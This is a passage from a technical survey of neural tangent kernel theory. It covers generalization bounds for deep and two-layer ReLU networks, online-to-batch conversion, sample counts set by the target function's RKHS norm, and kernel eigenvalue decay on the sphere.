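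The term LR²/(2ηm) comes from the starting distance, whose square is at most LR²/m. The term ηLmn comes from the gradients, whose squared length is at most of order Lm. A larger step size η shrinks the distance term and increases the gradient term. The two terms balance when η is of order R/(m√n), which makes both of order LR√n. Dividing by n gives the theorem's LR/√n. The factor L appears because each of the L layers contributes to both the squared distance and the squared gradient length.

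This argument does not require the network to fit the training data. Theorem 3.3 does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, unlike the two-layer theorem.

### Turning a running loss into a test error

So far the proof bounds the loss that the network incurs on each example just before learning from it. The last step, online-to-batch conversion, turns this into a bound on the loss on new data. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile proved in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* that the conversion works for any algorithm that processes examples one at a time and any bounded loss.

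The network W⁽ⁱ⁾ depends only on examples 1 to i − 1. Example i is new to it, so whether it classifies example i correctly is an unbiased trial of its test error. One trial says very little about one network. But the n deviations, each with mean zero given everything that came before, largely cancel when added up, and a standard inequality for such sums (Hoeffding–Azuma) limits what is left. With probability at least 1 − δ,

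average test error of W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ⁿ⁾ ≤ share of examples misclassified on first sight + √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.03. Unlike the Rademacher argument in the two-layer proof, the argument here does not use a measure of the complexity of a function class, because it does not need a result that holds for all functions in a class at once.

The argument depends on using each example once. On a second pass, the network has already learned from example i, so its error on that example no longer estimates the test error. The theorem is about a network chosen at random from the run because the average error over the run is exactly the expected error of such a network. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead average the predictions to get a single predictor, but they do this for a convex loss, and the classification error is not convex. The monograph *Online Learning*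 (2019) describes Cutkosky's later conversion, which gives guarantees for the last iterate after a small change to the algorithm. Cao and Gu left the last iterate to future work.

The conversion sometimes makes the bound looser. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) acknowledges that the conversion adds a factor of log n to its method's error bound, a factor that earlier work had proved unnecessary. Such a factor would make little difference to Cao and Gu's result, because they drop logarithms when they restate it in terms of the kernel.

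### The bound in terms of the kernel matrix

Corollary 3.10 uses the kernel matrix Θ to determine how large R must be for a given dataset, which Theorem 3.3 leaves unspecified. The entries of Θ are the limits of ∇f₀(xᵢ)·∇f₀(xⱼ)/m as the width grows. Since the gradient includes the weights of every layer, Θ is a sum of L contributions, one per layer. Its diagonal entries are all (L + 1)/2.

The task is to find a function in the NTRF class with a training loss of at most 1/√n, and to work out how large its weights must be. The cross-entropy loss falls to 1/√n at a margin B of roughly ½ log n, or 4.6 for 10,000 examples. Functions in this class add to the initial network's outputs, which may have the wrong sign. If the largest of these outputs has size B′, it is enough to add a function with the right sign and a size of at least B + B′ on every training input.

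Now take any vector ỹ with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1 for all i, that is, any set of targets with the right signs and sizes of at least 1. Multiply it by B + B′ and look for the shortest W that fits the result exactly. As in the earlier minimum-norm calculation, its squared length is a quadratic form in the inverse kernel matrix, here (B + B′)² ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/m, up to a factor of 2 that covers the difference between the finite network and its limit. The radius R is therefore √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ) times a logarithmic factor. Substituting it into Theorem 3.3 and choosing the best ỹ gives

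error ≤ Õ( L · min over ỹ of √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n) ) + O( √(log(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ omits logarithmic factors as well as constants. Like H∞ in the two-layer theorem, Θ must be positive definite, and the network must be wide enough for its gradients to match Θ closely. Choosing ỹ = y gives the familiar √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n).

The freedom in ỹ exists because a classifier only has to get the sign right. A prediction of 1.9 for a label of 1 is an error in regression, but in classification it is correct and more confident. For example, take three inputs on the unit circle, spaced 26 degrees apart so that neighbours have x·x′ = 0.9, with labels −1, +1 and +1 in order. With the two-layer Θ, fitting these labels exactly takes a squared norm of 12.5. The smallest-norm function that takes the values −1 and +1 on the first two inputs has a squared norm of only 9.8, and its value at the third is 1.86. Lowering that value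 to 1 increases the norm without correcting any mistakes. The minimisation over ỹ avoids this increase. A support vector machine, an older kernel classifier, solves the same problem by finding the smallest-norm function with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

The corollary has a small gap. Its step size is proportional to the minimised norm, which depends on all n labels. Every network in the run therefore depends on every label, and W⁽ⁱ⁾ is no longer strictly independent of example i. One could repair this by proving the theorem for a grid of radii at once and using the step size for the nearest radius, much as Arora and colleagues handled a range of distances. This would make the logarithmic term slightly larger.

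### Is it sharper than the two-layer bound?

Cao and Gu describe their result as more general and tighter than that of Arora and colleagues. For L = 2, the two kernel matrices are related by

Θ = H∞ + S, where Sᵢⱼ = 2E[σ(w·xᵢ)σ(w·xⱼ)]

and w is a standard Gaussian vector. The matrix S comes from training the output weights. It is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀSv is never negative, so Θ dominates H∞, and yᵀΘ⁻¹y is at most yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y for any labels. This makes sense in terms of weights: with more of them free to move, the shortest way to fit the labels cannot get longer.

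For two inputs with x·x′ = 0.9, the kernel-weighted label norm falls from 2.3 to 0.72 for equal labels and from 17.5 to 9.8 for opposite labels. Its square root falls by a factor of 1.8 for equal labels and 1.3 for opposite labels.

But domination alone does not make a bound sharper. The matrix 100H∞ also dominates H∞ and reduces the label norm a hundredfold, yet it gives the same minimum-norm interpolant. The trace of the kernel matrix corrects for this scaling in the Rademacher argument. The diagonal entries of Θ are 3/2, three times those of H∞, so a Rademacher bound based on Θ would have an extra factor of √3, or about 1.7. It would be about as tight as the H∞ bound for equal labels and looser for opposite ones.

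The explicit factors in Cao and Gu's bound outweigh the gain of 1.3 or 1.8. The leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound has a factor of √2 in front of the square root. With L = 2 and 10,000 examples, Cao and Gu's proof puts at least 13 there (the product of L, the margin B of 4.6 and the √2 from the matrix approximation), before the unspecified constant of Theorem 3.3. The two theorems also bound different quantities, and neither result implies the other. Arora and colleagues bound the loss of the final network, trained to convergence on the squared error, while Cao and Gu bound the average classification error during a single pass with cross-entropy. Cao and Gu's claim holds for the order of the bound at a fixed depth, ignoring logarithms, but not for the computed values.

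The main advance is that the bound covers deep networks, although depth alone does not improve it. The eigenvalues of Θ add up to n(L + 1)/2, so ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ is at least 2/(L + 1) for any admissible ỹ. The leading term is therefore at least L√(2/((L + 1)n)), a minimum that is 2.6 times as large at ten layers as at two. A deeper network gets a better guarantee only if its kernel suits the labels well enough to outweigh this increase.

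Cao and Gu also claim an improvement over two papers that compare trained two-layer networks with random features. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, ran SGD on both layers with the hinge loss. They proved that at some step the expected loss is at most ε above that of any combination of the initial hidden neurons whose output weights have length at most C/√m. The required width and number of steps depend on the constant C. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, proved that, for regression, gradient descent on both layers of a very wide network gives nearly the same function as training the output weights alone.

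In both papers, the functions in each reference class differ only in their output weights. The NTRF class at L = 2 also contains the functions obtained by changing the hidden weights, so its best training loss cannot be higher. Cao and Gu call this comparison informal because the activation functions and initial distributions differ.

The scale of the initial weights differs too. E and colleagues start the output weights at ±β, which multiplies the hidden layer's part of the tangent kernel by β². For β = 1/√m, one of the values they suggest, this part vanishes as the network widens. The smaller class is then correct for their network, so a better proof would not enlarge it.

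### The calculation on MNIST

One of the NeurIPS reviews (2019) of the paper asked how small the training-loss term of Theorem 3.3 gets in practice. An appendix to the paper estimates this for a five-layer fully connected network on two classes of MNIST, the digits 3 and 8. Finding the best function in F(R) is a convex problem, which Cao and Gu solved approximately for several radii and widths. They used projected SGD, a version of SGD that moves the weights back into the allowed region whenever they leave it. The term fell as R grew, as it must, because a larger class contains every smaller one. They did not add LR/√n, which grows with R, so their results do not show which radius minimises the whole bound.

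For the corollary, Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) after randomly flipping a growing share of the labels. They used the actual labels instead of searching for the best ỹ, so the values are somewhat too high. The quantity was small when most labels were correct and rose as more were flipped. It could exceed 1 when half were flipped and the labels were pure noise. They take this as evidence that their bounds are "informative and can provide practical insight".

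The calculation shows that real labels suit the kernel of a five-layer network far better than random labels do, as Arora and colleagues had found for two layers. It is less informative about the size of the bound, because it leaves out the factor L, the logarithms and the constants. With five layers and 10,000 examples, L and the margin B alone multiply the plotted quantity by 23, so the plotted quantity would have to be below about 0.04 for the bound on the error rate to fall below 1. Cao and Gu did not measure the test error of a trained network for comparison.

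## How does the norm of the target function set the number of samples needed?

Both bounds depend on the kernel-weighted label norm, yᵀK⁻¹y, so neither gives a rate until we make an assumption about the labels. The simplest assumption is that yᵢ = g(xᵢ) for every training example, where g is a fixed target function with finite RKHS norm ‖g‖.

### The target's norm limits the label norm

The target g passes through all the training points, since the labels are its values there. The minimum-norm interpolant, written f* below, therefore cannot have a larger norm than g:

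yᵀK⁻¹y = ‖f*‖² ≤ ‖g‖².

The proof in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) also gives the size of the gap. The difference g − f* is zero at every training input, which makes it orthogonal to f*, as with the weight vectors of the linearised network. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖g‖² = ‖f*‖² + ‖g − f*‖².

The last term is the squared norm of the part of the target that the sample leaves undetermined.

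The limit ‖g‖² does not depend on n. Substituting it into the leading term of the two-layer bound gives

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) ≤ ‖g‖√(2/n),

which is at most ε once n reaches 2‖g‖²/ε². A target with twice the norm needs four times as many samples, and so does an error half as large.

For any target whose label norm stays below a constant M_g at every sample size, Arora and colleagues give the required number of samples as O((M_g + log(1/δ))/ε²). This omits a slowly growing factor, because the second term of their bound contains log(n/λ₀), and the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ shrinks as the sample grows. In *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021) prove that for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, λ₀ falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(d−1)), but no faster than a power of n. The omitted factor is therefore logarithmic in n when the input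 dimension d is fixed.

### More data can only raise the label norm

Suppose we add the training examples one at a time and update the minimum-norm interpolant after each. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, show that example i raises the squared norm by exactly

(error on example i just before adding it)² / s²,

where s is the distance from the gradient vector φ(xᵢ) to the span of the earlier ones. The new weight vector must still fit the old examples, so it equals the old one plus a step perpendicular to all earlier gradient vectors. The shortest such step runs along the perpendicular part of φ(xᵢ), which has length s. A step of length r in that direction changes the prediction at xᵢ by rs, so correcting an error e takes a step of length e/s. The step is perpendicular to the old weight vector, so the squared lengths add.

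For example, for the two inputs with x·x′ = 0.9, fitting only the first, with a label of 1, gives an interpolant with squared norm 2 that predicts 0.77 at the second. If the second label is 1, the error there is 0.23, and fitting both labels raises the squared norm to 2.3. If the second label is −1, the error is 1.77, and the squared norm rises to 17.5.

For a target of finite norm, these increases add up to at most ‖g‖². In the two-layer kernel, s² is at most 1/2, so the squared errors add up to at most ‖g‖²/2, however long the sequence. As in Cao and Gu's proof, each error is on an example that the interpolant has not yet used. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected squared error, averaged over the run, is therefore at most ‖g‖²/(2n), and the expected absolute error is at most ‖g‖/√(2n). That is half the leading term above, so the same error bound would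 need only a quarter of the samples. But this result covers exact kernel interpolants, on average over the run, while the theorem of Arora and colleagues covers one trained network with high probability.

The gain is larger for classification. Liang and Recht prove that the average of the interpolants has an expected error rate of at most about half the label norm divided by n. If the labels are ±1 and the label norm never exceeds 40, about 200 examples guarantee an error rate of 10% and about 2,000 guarantee 1%. The leading term of the other bound reaches these rates only with 8,000 and 800,000 examples. The number of samples needed depends on the norm in both results, but it grows as 1/ε in Liang and Recht's bound and as 1/ε² in the other.

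The label norm never falls as samples are added, so it either levels off or grows without limit. If it levels off, the interpolants converge to a function in the RKHS that agrees with the target at every input in the sequence. If the inputs eventually fill the sphere and the target is continuous, that function is the target. Under these conditions, the label norm has a finite limit exactly when the target has a finite norm, and that limit is ‖g‖². If the target has infinite norm, the leading term falls more slowly than 1/√n. For example, if the label norm grows like √n, the leading term falls like n^(−1/4).

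### Which powers the two-layer kernel contains

To find the norm of a particular target, write t = x·x′ and replace arccos t with π/2 − arcsin t in the two-layer kernel. It becomes

k(x, x′) = t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + 3t⁶/(80π) + …

The series contains only t and the even powers t², t⁴, t⁶ and so on, each with a positive coefficient.

Each power (x·x′)ᵖ is itself a kernel, because it is the inner product of two vectors that list all products of p coordinates of x and of x′. The function (βᵀx)ᵖ is linear in the vector for x, and its coefficients form a vector of Euclidean length ‖β‖ᵖ. If the series contains the term bₚtᵖ, these features are scaled by √bₚ, so the coefficients must be multiplied by 1/√bₚ to give the same function. The norm of α(βᵀx)ᵖ is therefore at most |α|·‖β‖ᵖ/√bₚ. It can be smaller, because other terms of the series may also contribute to the function.

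For a linear target βᵀx with ‖β‖ = 1, the coefficient is 1/4 and the norm is at most 2. We can show that it is exactly 2 with a dataset whose inputs are the d coordinate directions and their opposites. The kernel is 1/2 at t = 1 and zero at t = 0 and t = −1, so the kernel matrix is half the identity. The labels are the coordinates of β and their negatives, so the label norm is 2 × 2‖β‖² = 4. The label norm is at most ‖g‖², so ‖g‖ is at least 2. The leading term is then at most √(8/n), which is 0.1 for 800 samples.

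Arora and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 bounds √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) by 3p|α|·‖β‖ᵖ for every power in the series, meaning p = 1 or any even p. For the linear target this is 3 instead of 2, which raises the number of samples to 1,800. Their proof gives 2 for p = 1 and √(2π)(p − 1) for even p, and the theorem rounds both up to 3p. From p = 4 onwards, the series coefficients give smaller values than the proof does. The table lists the number of samples that brings the leading term to 0.1 when α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1.

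| Target | Norm at most, from the series | Samples | Norm at most, from Theorem 6.1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βᵀx | 2 | 800 | 3 | 1,800 |
| (βᵀx)² | 2.51 | 1,260 | 6 | 7,200 |
| (βᵀx)⁴ | 6.14 | 7,540 | 12 | 28,800 |
| (βᵀx)⁶ | 9.15 | 16,760 | 18 | 64,800 |

An error of 0.1 is informative only if the target's values are usually larger than that. In high dimensions, βᵀx averages about 0.8/√d in absolute value on uniformly spread inputs, so the bound's leading term is smaller than the error from always predicting zero only when n exceeds about 12.6d.

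The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so sums of these powers also have finite norm. Corollary 6.2 in the paper bounds that norm by the sum of 3pⱼ|αⱼ|·‖βⱼ‖^pⱼ over the terms. A sum of these powers is a two-layer network with polynomial activation functions, first-layer weights βⱼ and output weights αⱼ.

### Why odd powers from 3 upwards are missing

The missing powers are due to the shape of the ReLU. For any number z, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A neuron without a bias (a trainable constant added to its input) computes max(0, w·x), so it is a linear function of x plus an even function, meaning one that takes the same value at x and −x. The same is true of any weighted sum of such neurons. The cube (βᵀx)³ changes sign between x and −x and is not linear, so the network cannot represent it exactly on the whole sphere. This limitation comes from the architecture, so it would remain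 even if the kernel changed during training.

On a circle, the cube splits into cos³θ = ¾cos θ + ¼cos 3θ. The kernel can learn the first part but never the second, so its error can't fall below a tenth of the target's mean square. Ju and colleagues prove that every target outside the closure of the learnable class has such a minimum error, at any sample size. They give the minimum for a cube as the cube's full size, but only the cos 3θ part is unlearnable. In their simulation with 50 training points on a circle and a target built from the frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the interpolant had a higher test error than always predicting zero. A real two-layer network trained by gradient descent showed the same trend.

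*Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction by adding a bias, a constant appended to the input, which becomes (x/√2, 1/√2). This replaces t with (1 + t)/2 in the kernel, and the new series contains every power of t with a positive coefficient. From these coefficients, the norm of (βᵀx)³ is at most about 8.9, so 15,700 samples bring the leading term to 0.1. For the linear target, the bias raises the number of samples from 800 to 940.

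A second hidden layer has the same effect as a bias. *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) shows that the kernel of a bias-free network with two hidden layers can learn polynomials of any finite degree, including odd ones. This is because the outputs of the first hidden layer are never negative, so x and −x no longer produce opposite inputs to the next layer.

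Agarwala and colleagues doubted that the missing powers matter in practice. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to predict the gravitational force on a body, and adding a constant input made little difference. They suggested that the gap might be a weakness of the proof. For uniformly spread inputs, the error floor that Ju and colleagues proved rules this out. But the gravity data consisted of positions between 0 and 1 and masses between 0 and 10, so no two inputs pointed in opposite directions. On such data, an even function can match an odd target at every input, so the missing powers are an obstacle only when the data contain nearly opposite inputs.

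### Quadratic, cosine and arctangent targets

Arora and colleagues apply the sum rule to three nonlinear examples. The paper labels the resulting sums M_g, its symbol for the upper bound on yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. But the sums are upper bounds on the square root of that quantity, so one has to square them before calculating how many samples are needed.

A quadratic target xᵀAx, with A a symmetric matrix, is a sum of squares (βⱼᵀx)² weighted by the eigenvalues of A. The sum rule bounds its norm by a constant times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The t² term of the kernel gives a smaller bound, √(2π) times the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, because xᵀAx is a single linear function of the products of two coordinates. If A has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1 each, the sum is 10 and the square root is 1. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the norm, so the second bound gives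 a hundredth of the samples, ignoring the constants.

For the cosine target cos(βᵀx) − 1, the Taylor series contains only even powers, and Corollary 6.2 bounds the norm by 3‖β‖sinh‖β‖. This bound grows exponentially with ‖β‖, which sets how fast the cosine oscillates. With the kernel's own coefficients, bringing the leading term to 0.1 takes 460 samples at ‖β‖ = 1 and about 61 million at ‖β‖ = 5.

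These upper limits can be far too high. The sum rule takes the absolute value of every coefficient, so it ignores cancellation between terms. Agarwala and colleagues, who extend the rule to all functions with a convergent power series, give the example of exp(−z²), which gets the same limit as the much larger function exp(z²). Their result for gravity is looser still. For five bodies and the range of distances in their experiment, the formula in their proof gives more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ samples for an error of 0.1. Their networks learned the force among hundreds of bodies to a small error from about five million examples.

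The arctangent target is φ(βᵀx), with φ(z) = z·arctan(z/2) and ‖β‖ ≤ 1. The coefficients of its series shrink by a factor of about four from one even power to the next, which easily outweighs the growth in the norms of those powers. The target's norm is therefore at most about 1.6, and 500 samples are enough to bring the leading term of the error bound down to 0.1.

Arora and colleagues chose this arctangent function to compare their smoothness condition with an earlier one. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD can learn any smaller two-layer network whose activation functions are smooth enough. They measure smoothness with two weighted sums of the coefficients in the activation function's power series Σ cᵢzⁱ. The sum that determines the number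 of samples weights |cᵢ| by (i + 1)^1.75. The sum that determines the width weights |cᵢ| by at least Cⁱ, where C is a large constant such as 10,000. With that value of C, the terms of the second sum grow roughly like 5,000ⁱ for the arctangent function, so the sum is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the measure that fails concerns the width, while the measure for the number of samples is finite. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cut off the series for the sigmoid and tanh functions at a degree of order log(1/ε), which changes each function by at most ε. The same step works for the arctangent function, but it requires a width that grows at least as fast as roughly the twelfth power of 1/ε.

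Their theorem also allows a bias, so it covers odd activation functions such as tanh, which the bias-free kernel can't learn. The labels don't have to be exact values of the target. If the best target in the class has some error, the trained network's error is at most ε higher. The argument from ‖g‖ needs exact labels, because g must pass through every training point.

### Knowing the target or knowing the labels

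The bound has two forms, one using the label norm and the other the target norm. The data-dependent form, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), requires only the sample and holds for any labels. When the labels are exact, it is never larger than the a priori form, ‖g‖√(2/n). But its value on one sample doesn't show how the bound would change with more data. The a priori form gives a rate and a sample size before anyone collects data, but it requires knowing the target's norm, and for tasks such as labelling photographs nobody has a formula for the target function.

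A priori bounds remain the usual form in theoretical work, and they differ in which error they limit. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the target lies in the kernel's RKHS and bounds the error at every input at once, rather than the average error. For ReLU networks, this bound falls only as n^(−1/(2d)), up to logarithms, so with d = 10 input dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as many samples. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), which studies nested regression problems, uses a source condition, which measures the target's smoothness relative to the kernel and includes a finite RKHS norm as one case.

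One can estimate an unknown target's norm by computing yᵀK⁻¹y on larger and larger samples. If the labels are exact, this quantity rises towards ‖g‖², so any single value is only a lower bound. For the linear target, it is 2 on the d coordinate directions alone and reaches its final value of 4 when their opposites are added.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) proposes replacing the norm with the alignment between target and kernel, which takes less computation. The alignment is the average of g(x)k(x, x′)g(x′) over independent pairs of inputs, so one can estimate it from labelled examples without inverting a matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖g‖² is at least (the mean of g²)² divided by the alignment. A low alignment therefore proves that the norm is large, but the norm can also be large when the alignment is high. For example, adding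 a tiny multiple of (βᵀx)³ to a linear target barely changes the alignment, yet on the whole sphere it makes the norm infinite under the bias-free kernel.

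## Which functions have a small norm?

The power series of the two-layer kernel gives upper bounds on the norms of certain polynomials. An expansion in the kernel's eigenfunctions gives the exact norm of any function. For ReLU networks, this expansion shows that a function with a finite norm must be smooth, and the required smoothness increases with the input dimension.

### The norm as a sum over eigenfunctions

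An eigenfunction e of a kernel is the counterpart, for a whole distribution of inputs, of an eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Averaging k(x, x′)e(x′) over random inputs x′ gives back the same function times a number, μe(x), and μ is the eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … are orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero, and we scale each to a mean square of 1. The kernel is then the sum of μᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(x′) over all i. Up to a rotation, which changes no lengths, the gradient vector φ(x) therefore has entries √μᵢeᵢ(x). To produce the term aᵢeᵢ of a target g = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ, the matching weight must be aᵢ/√μᵢ, so

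‖g‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/μᵢ.

A component along an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm relative to its size, and a nonzero component along one with eigenvalue zero makes the norm infinite. The kernel-weighted label norm has the same form, since yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ. On a large sample, λᵢ is close to nμᵢ and (vᵢ·y)² is close to naᵢ² for the leading eigenvectors, so the factors of n cancel and each leading term is close to aᵢ²/μᵢ.

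### Frequencies on the sphere

If the inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, whatever the depth. In two dimensions these are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ, where θ is the position on the circle and the whole number k is the frequency (unrelated to the kernel k(x, x′)). In d dimensions, a harmonic of frequency k is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates. The number of independent harmonics of frequency k grows like k^(d−2) at high frequencies, and they all have the same eigenvalue, μₖ.

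Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the Fourier coefficients of H∞ on the circle. The resulting eigenvalues μₖ are 1/π² at k = 0, 1/8 at k = 1, (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) at even k, and zero at odd k from 3 upwards. The wave cos kθ has a mean square of 1/2, so its squared norm is 1/(2μₖ) for k ≥ 1. The last column gives the number of samples at which the leading term of the two-layer bound falls to 0.1.

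| Target | Eigenvalue | Squared norm | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 0.125 | 4 | 800 |
| cos 2θ | 0.0563 | 8.9 | 1,780 |
| cos 4θ | 0.00766 | 65 | 13,100 |
| cos 8θ | 0.00166 | 301 | 60,300 |
| cos 16θ | 0.00040 | 1,249 | 249,700 |

The first row is the linear target βᵀx, whose norm is 2, as before. At high frequencies, each doubling of k quadruples the number of samples required.

The squared norm grows faster with frequency in higher dimensions. Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel fall as k^(−d) at even frequencies k and are zero at odd frequencies from 3 upwards. With d = 10, doubling a high frequency multiplies the squared norm, and therefore the number of samples, by about 1,000. Their kernel comes from training both layers, but the gradients of the output weights contribute only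 a term of order k^(−d−2). The rate k^(−d) comes from the first layer, so it also holds for H∞.

### What the decay means for smoothness

Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its size by about k. The derivatives of g of order s therefore have a finite mean square when the sum of k²ˢ times the squared coefficients at frequency k is finite. The squared RKHS norm is this sum with s = d/2, up to constant factors, so a finite norm requires square-integrable derivatives up to order d/2. If d is odd, the sum itself defines the half derivative. For ReLU networks with a bias, *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (2023) identifies the RKHS with the Sobolev space of order d/2, the space of functions with that many square-integrable derivatives, and shows that the two norms differ by at most a constant factor.

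The ReLU kernel requires smoothness of order d/2, which is close to the minimum for any such kernel. The eigenvalues must have a finite sum, so the order must be above (d − 1)/2, which is only half a derivative lower.

Even in high dimensions, the requirement allows functions that are very steep in places. Bietti and Mairal show that functions of norm 1 can have arbitrarily large slopes. The norm limits how much g can change over a short distance r, which is at most of order ‖g‖√r. A narrow spike can have a small norm because it occupies very little of the sphere, so its large derivatives add little to an average. This agrees with the two-input example, where opposite labels on inputs separated by a small angle θ need a squared norm of about 4π/θ, so halving the angle only doubles the squared norm.

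The activation function also affects which functions have a small norm. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) shows that the NTK's eigenvalues fall faster for tanh and Gaussian activations than for the ReLU, so their RKHSs are smaller.

### How a bias restores the odd frequencies

The zero eigenvalues again correspond to the missing odd powers. H∞ is x·x′ times the share of neurons active on both inputs. That share is a constant plus an odd function of x·x′, so before it is multiplied by x·x′ it contains only frequency 0 and the odd frequencies.

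Basri and colleagues add a bias, as Agarwala and colleagues did, but initialise its weights at zero. The factor x·x′ becomes (x·x′ + 1)/2, so the new kernel is half of H∞ plus half of the share of neurons active on both inputs. The second term supplies the odd frequencies. On the circle, the eigenvalue at odd k from 3 upwards becomes 1/(2π²k²). The squared norm of the target cos 3θ falls from infinity to 9π², or about 89, and the target needs 17,800 samples. For even frequencies from 2 upwards, the eigenvalues halve and the squared norms double.

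*On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* finds that a bias about as large as a single input coordinate harms the two-layer interpolant when d is large, while a bias as large as the whole input vector avoids the problem. The three-layer kernel is much less sensitive to the size of the bias.

### Depth adds almost no new functions

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that making a fully connected ReLU network deeper does not let its kernel express more, apart from adding the missing odd frequencies. The eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) at every depth.

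The proof uses the kernel's behaviour where two inputs nearly coincide or are nearly opposite. If, for small t = 1 − x·x′, the kernel equals a polynomial in t plus a term of order t^ν, where ν is not a whole number, the eigenvalues generally fall as k^(−d−2ν+1). For the ReLU kernel, ν is 1/2 because the share of neurons that switch on or off between two inputs is proportional to the angle between them, which is about √(2t). Adding another layer changes the coefficient of √t but not the exponent.

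The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), is a standard kernel that was not derived from neural networks. It also has a √t term, since the distance between two unit inputs is √(2t). *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on the sphere, its RKHS contains the same functions as the RKHS of the NTK for a two-layer ReLU network with a bias. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) extends this result to every depth.

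In the kernel regime, if the network has a bias, depth cannot make an infinite norm finite. It can change a finite norm, but only by a bounded factor, which may depend on d and L. Geifman and colleagues found that deeper networks correspond to more sharply peaked Laplace kernels, with a larger c. In practice the differences are small. Bietti and Bach trained kernel classifiers on 50,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Going from two layers to five changed test accuracy from 98.49% to 98.46% on MNIST and from 90.65% to 90.50% on Fashion-MNIST. The Laplace kernel reached 98.39% and 90.38%.

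Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel regime is unsatisfactory for understanding the power of depth. Their theorem covers fully connected networks, and they leave open whether depth helps convolutional ones. They also show that with step activations, which output 0 or 1, training only the last layer gives a kernel whose function space does grow with depth.

Whether two kernels have the same function space does not determine whether they have similar errors. On 90 small datasets, Geifman and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81.95% for the NTK, 81.74% for a version of the Laplace kernel and 81.46% for a version of the Gaussian kernel. The Gaussian kernel is nearly as accurate as the other two even though its space is far smaller, containing only infinitely differentiable functions. With fewer than 5,000 examples per dataset, the largest eigenvalues probably matter more than how the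 smaller ones decay.

### Inputs off the sphere

Real inputs rarely have equal lengths. For a two-layer network without a bias, Bietti and Mairal show that the RKHS consists of the functions ‖x‖g(x/‖x‖), where g belongs to the RKHS on the sphere, and that each has the same norm as its g. Such a function doubles when the input doubles. A bias removes this restriction, because the input (x, 1), rescaled to length 1, lies on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions.

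Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this mapping in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* to find the eigenvalue decay for general regions of d-dimensional space. They order the eigenvalues by size instead of frequency, as is done in convergence rates for kernel regression. The i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−(d+1)/d), compared with i^(−d/(d−1)) on the sphere in d dimensions. Both the exponent and the smoothness requirement, about (d + 1)/2 derivatives, match those for the sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The result holds for a wide range of input distributions, not only the uniform one.

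### The norm of a single ReLU neuron

The target max(0, βᵀx) with ‖β‖ = 1 is about the simplest function a ReLU network can compute, since one hidden neuron is enough. On the circle it has a small norm under H∞. Its expansion contains the frequencies 0 and 1 and the even frequencies, and dividing the squared coefficients by the eigenvalues gives

‖g‖² = 1 + 1 + Σ 2/(k² + 1), summed over k = 2, 4, 6, …,

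which is about 2.71. About 540 samples bring the leading term to 0.1.

In higher dimensions the decay rates decide whether the sum is finite. Bietti and Bach give the eigenvalues of the kernel obtained by training only the output weights, and at even frequencies these fall as k^(−d−2). That kernel is the average of max(0, w·x)·max(0, w·x′) over random w, so its eigenvalue at frequency k is, up to a constant, the average squared coefficient of one neuron on a harmonic of that frequency. There are about k^(d−2) such harmonics, so the neuron's squared coefficients at frequency k add up to order k^(−4) in any dimension. Dividing by the NTK eigenvalue k^(−d) gives

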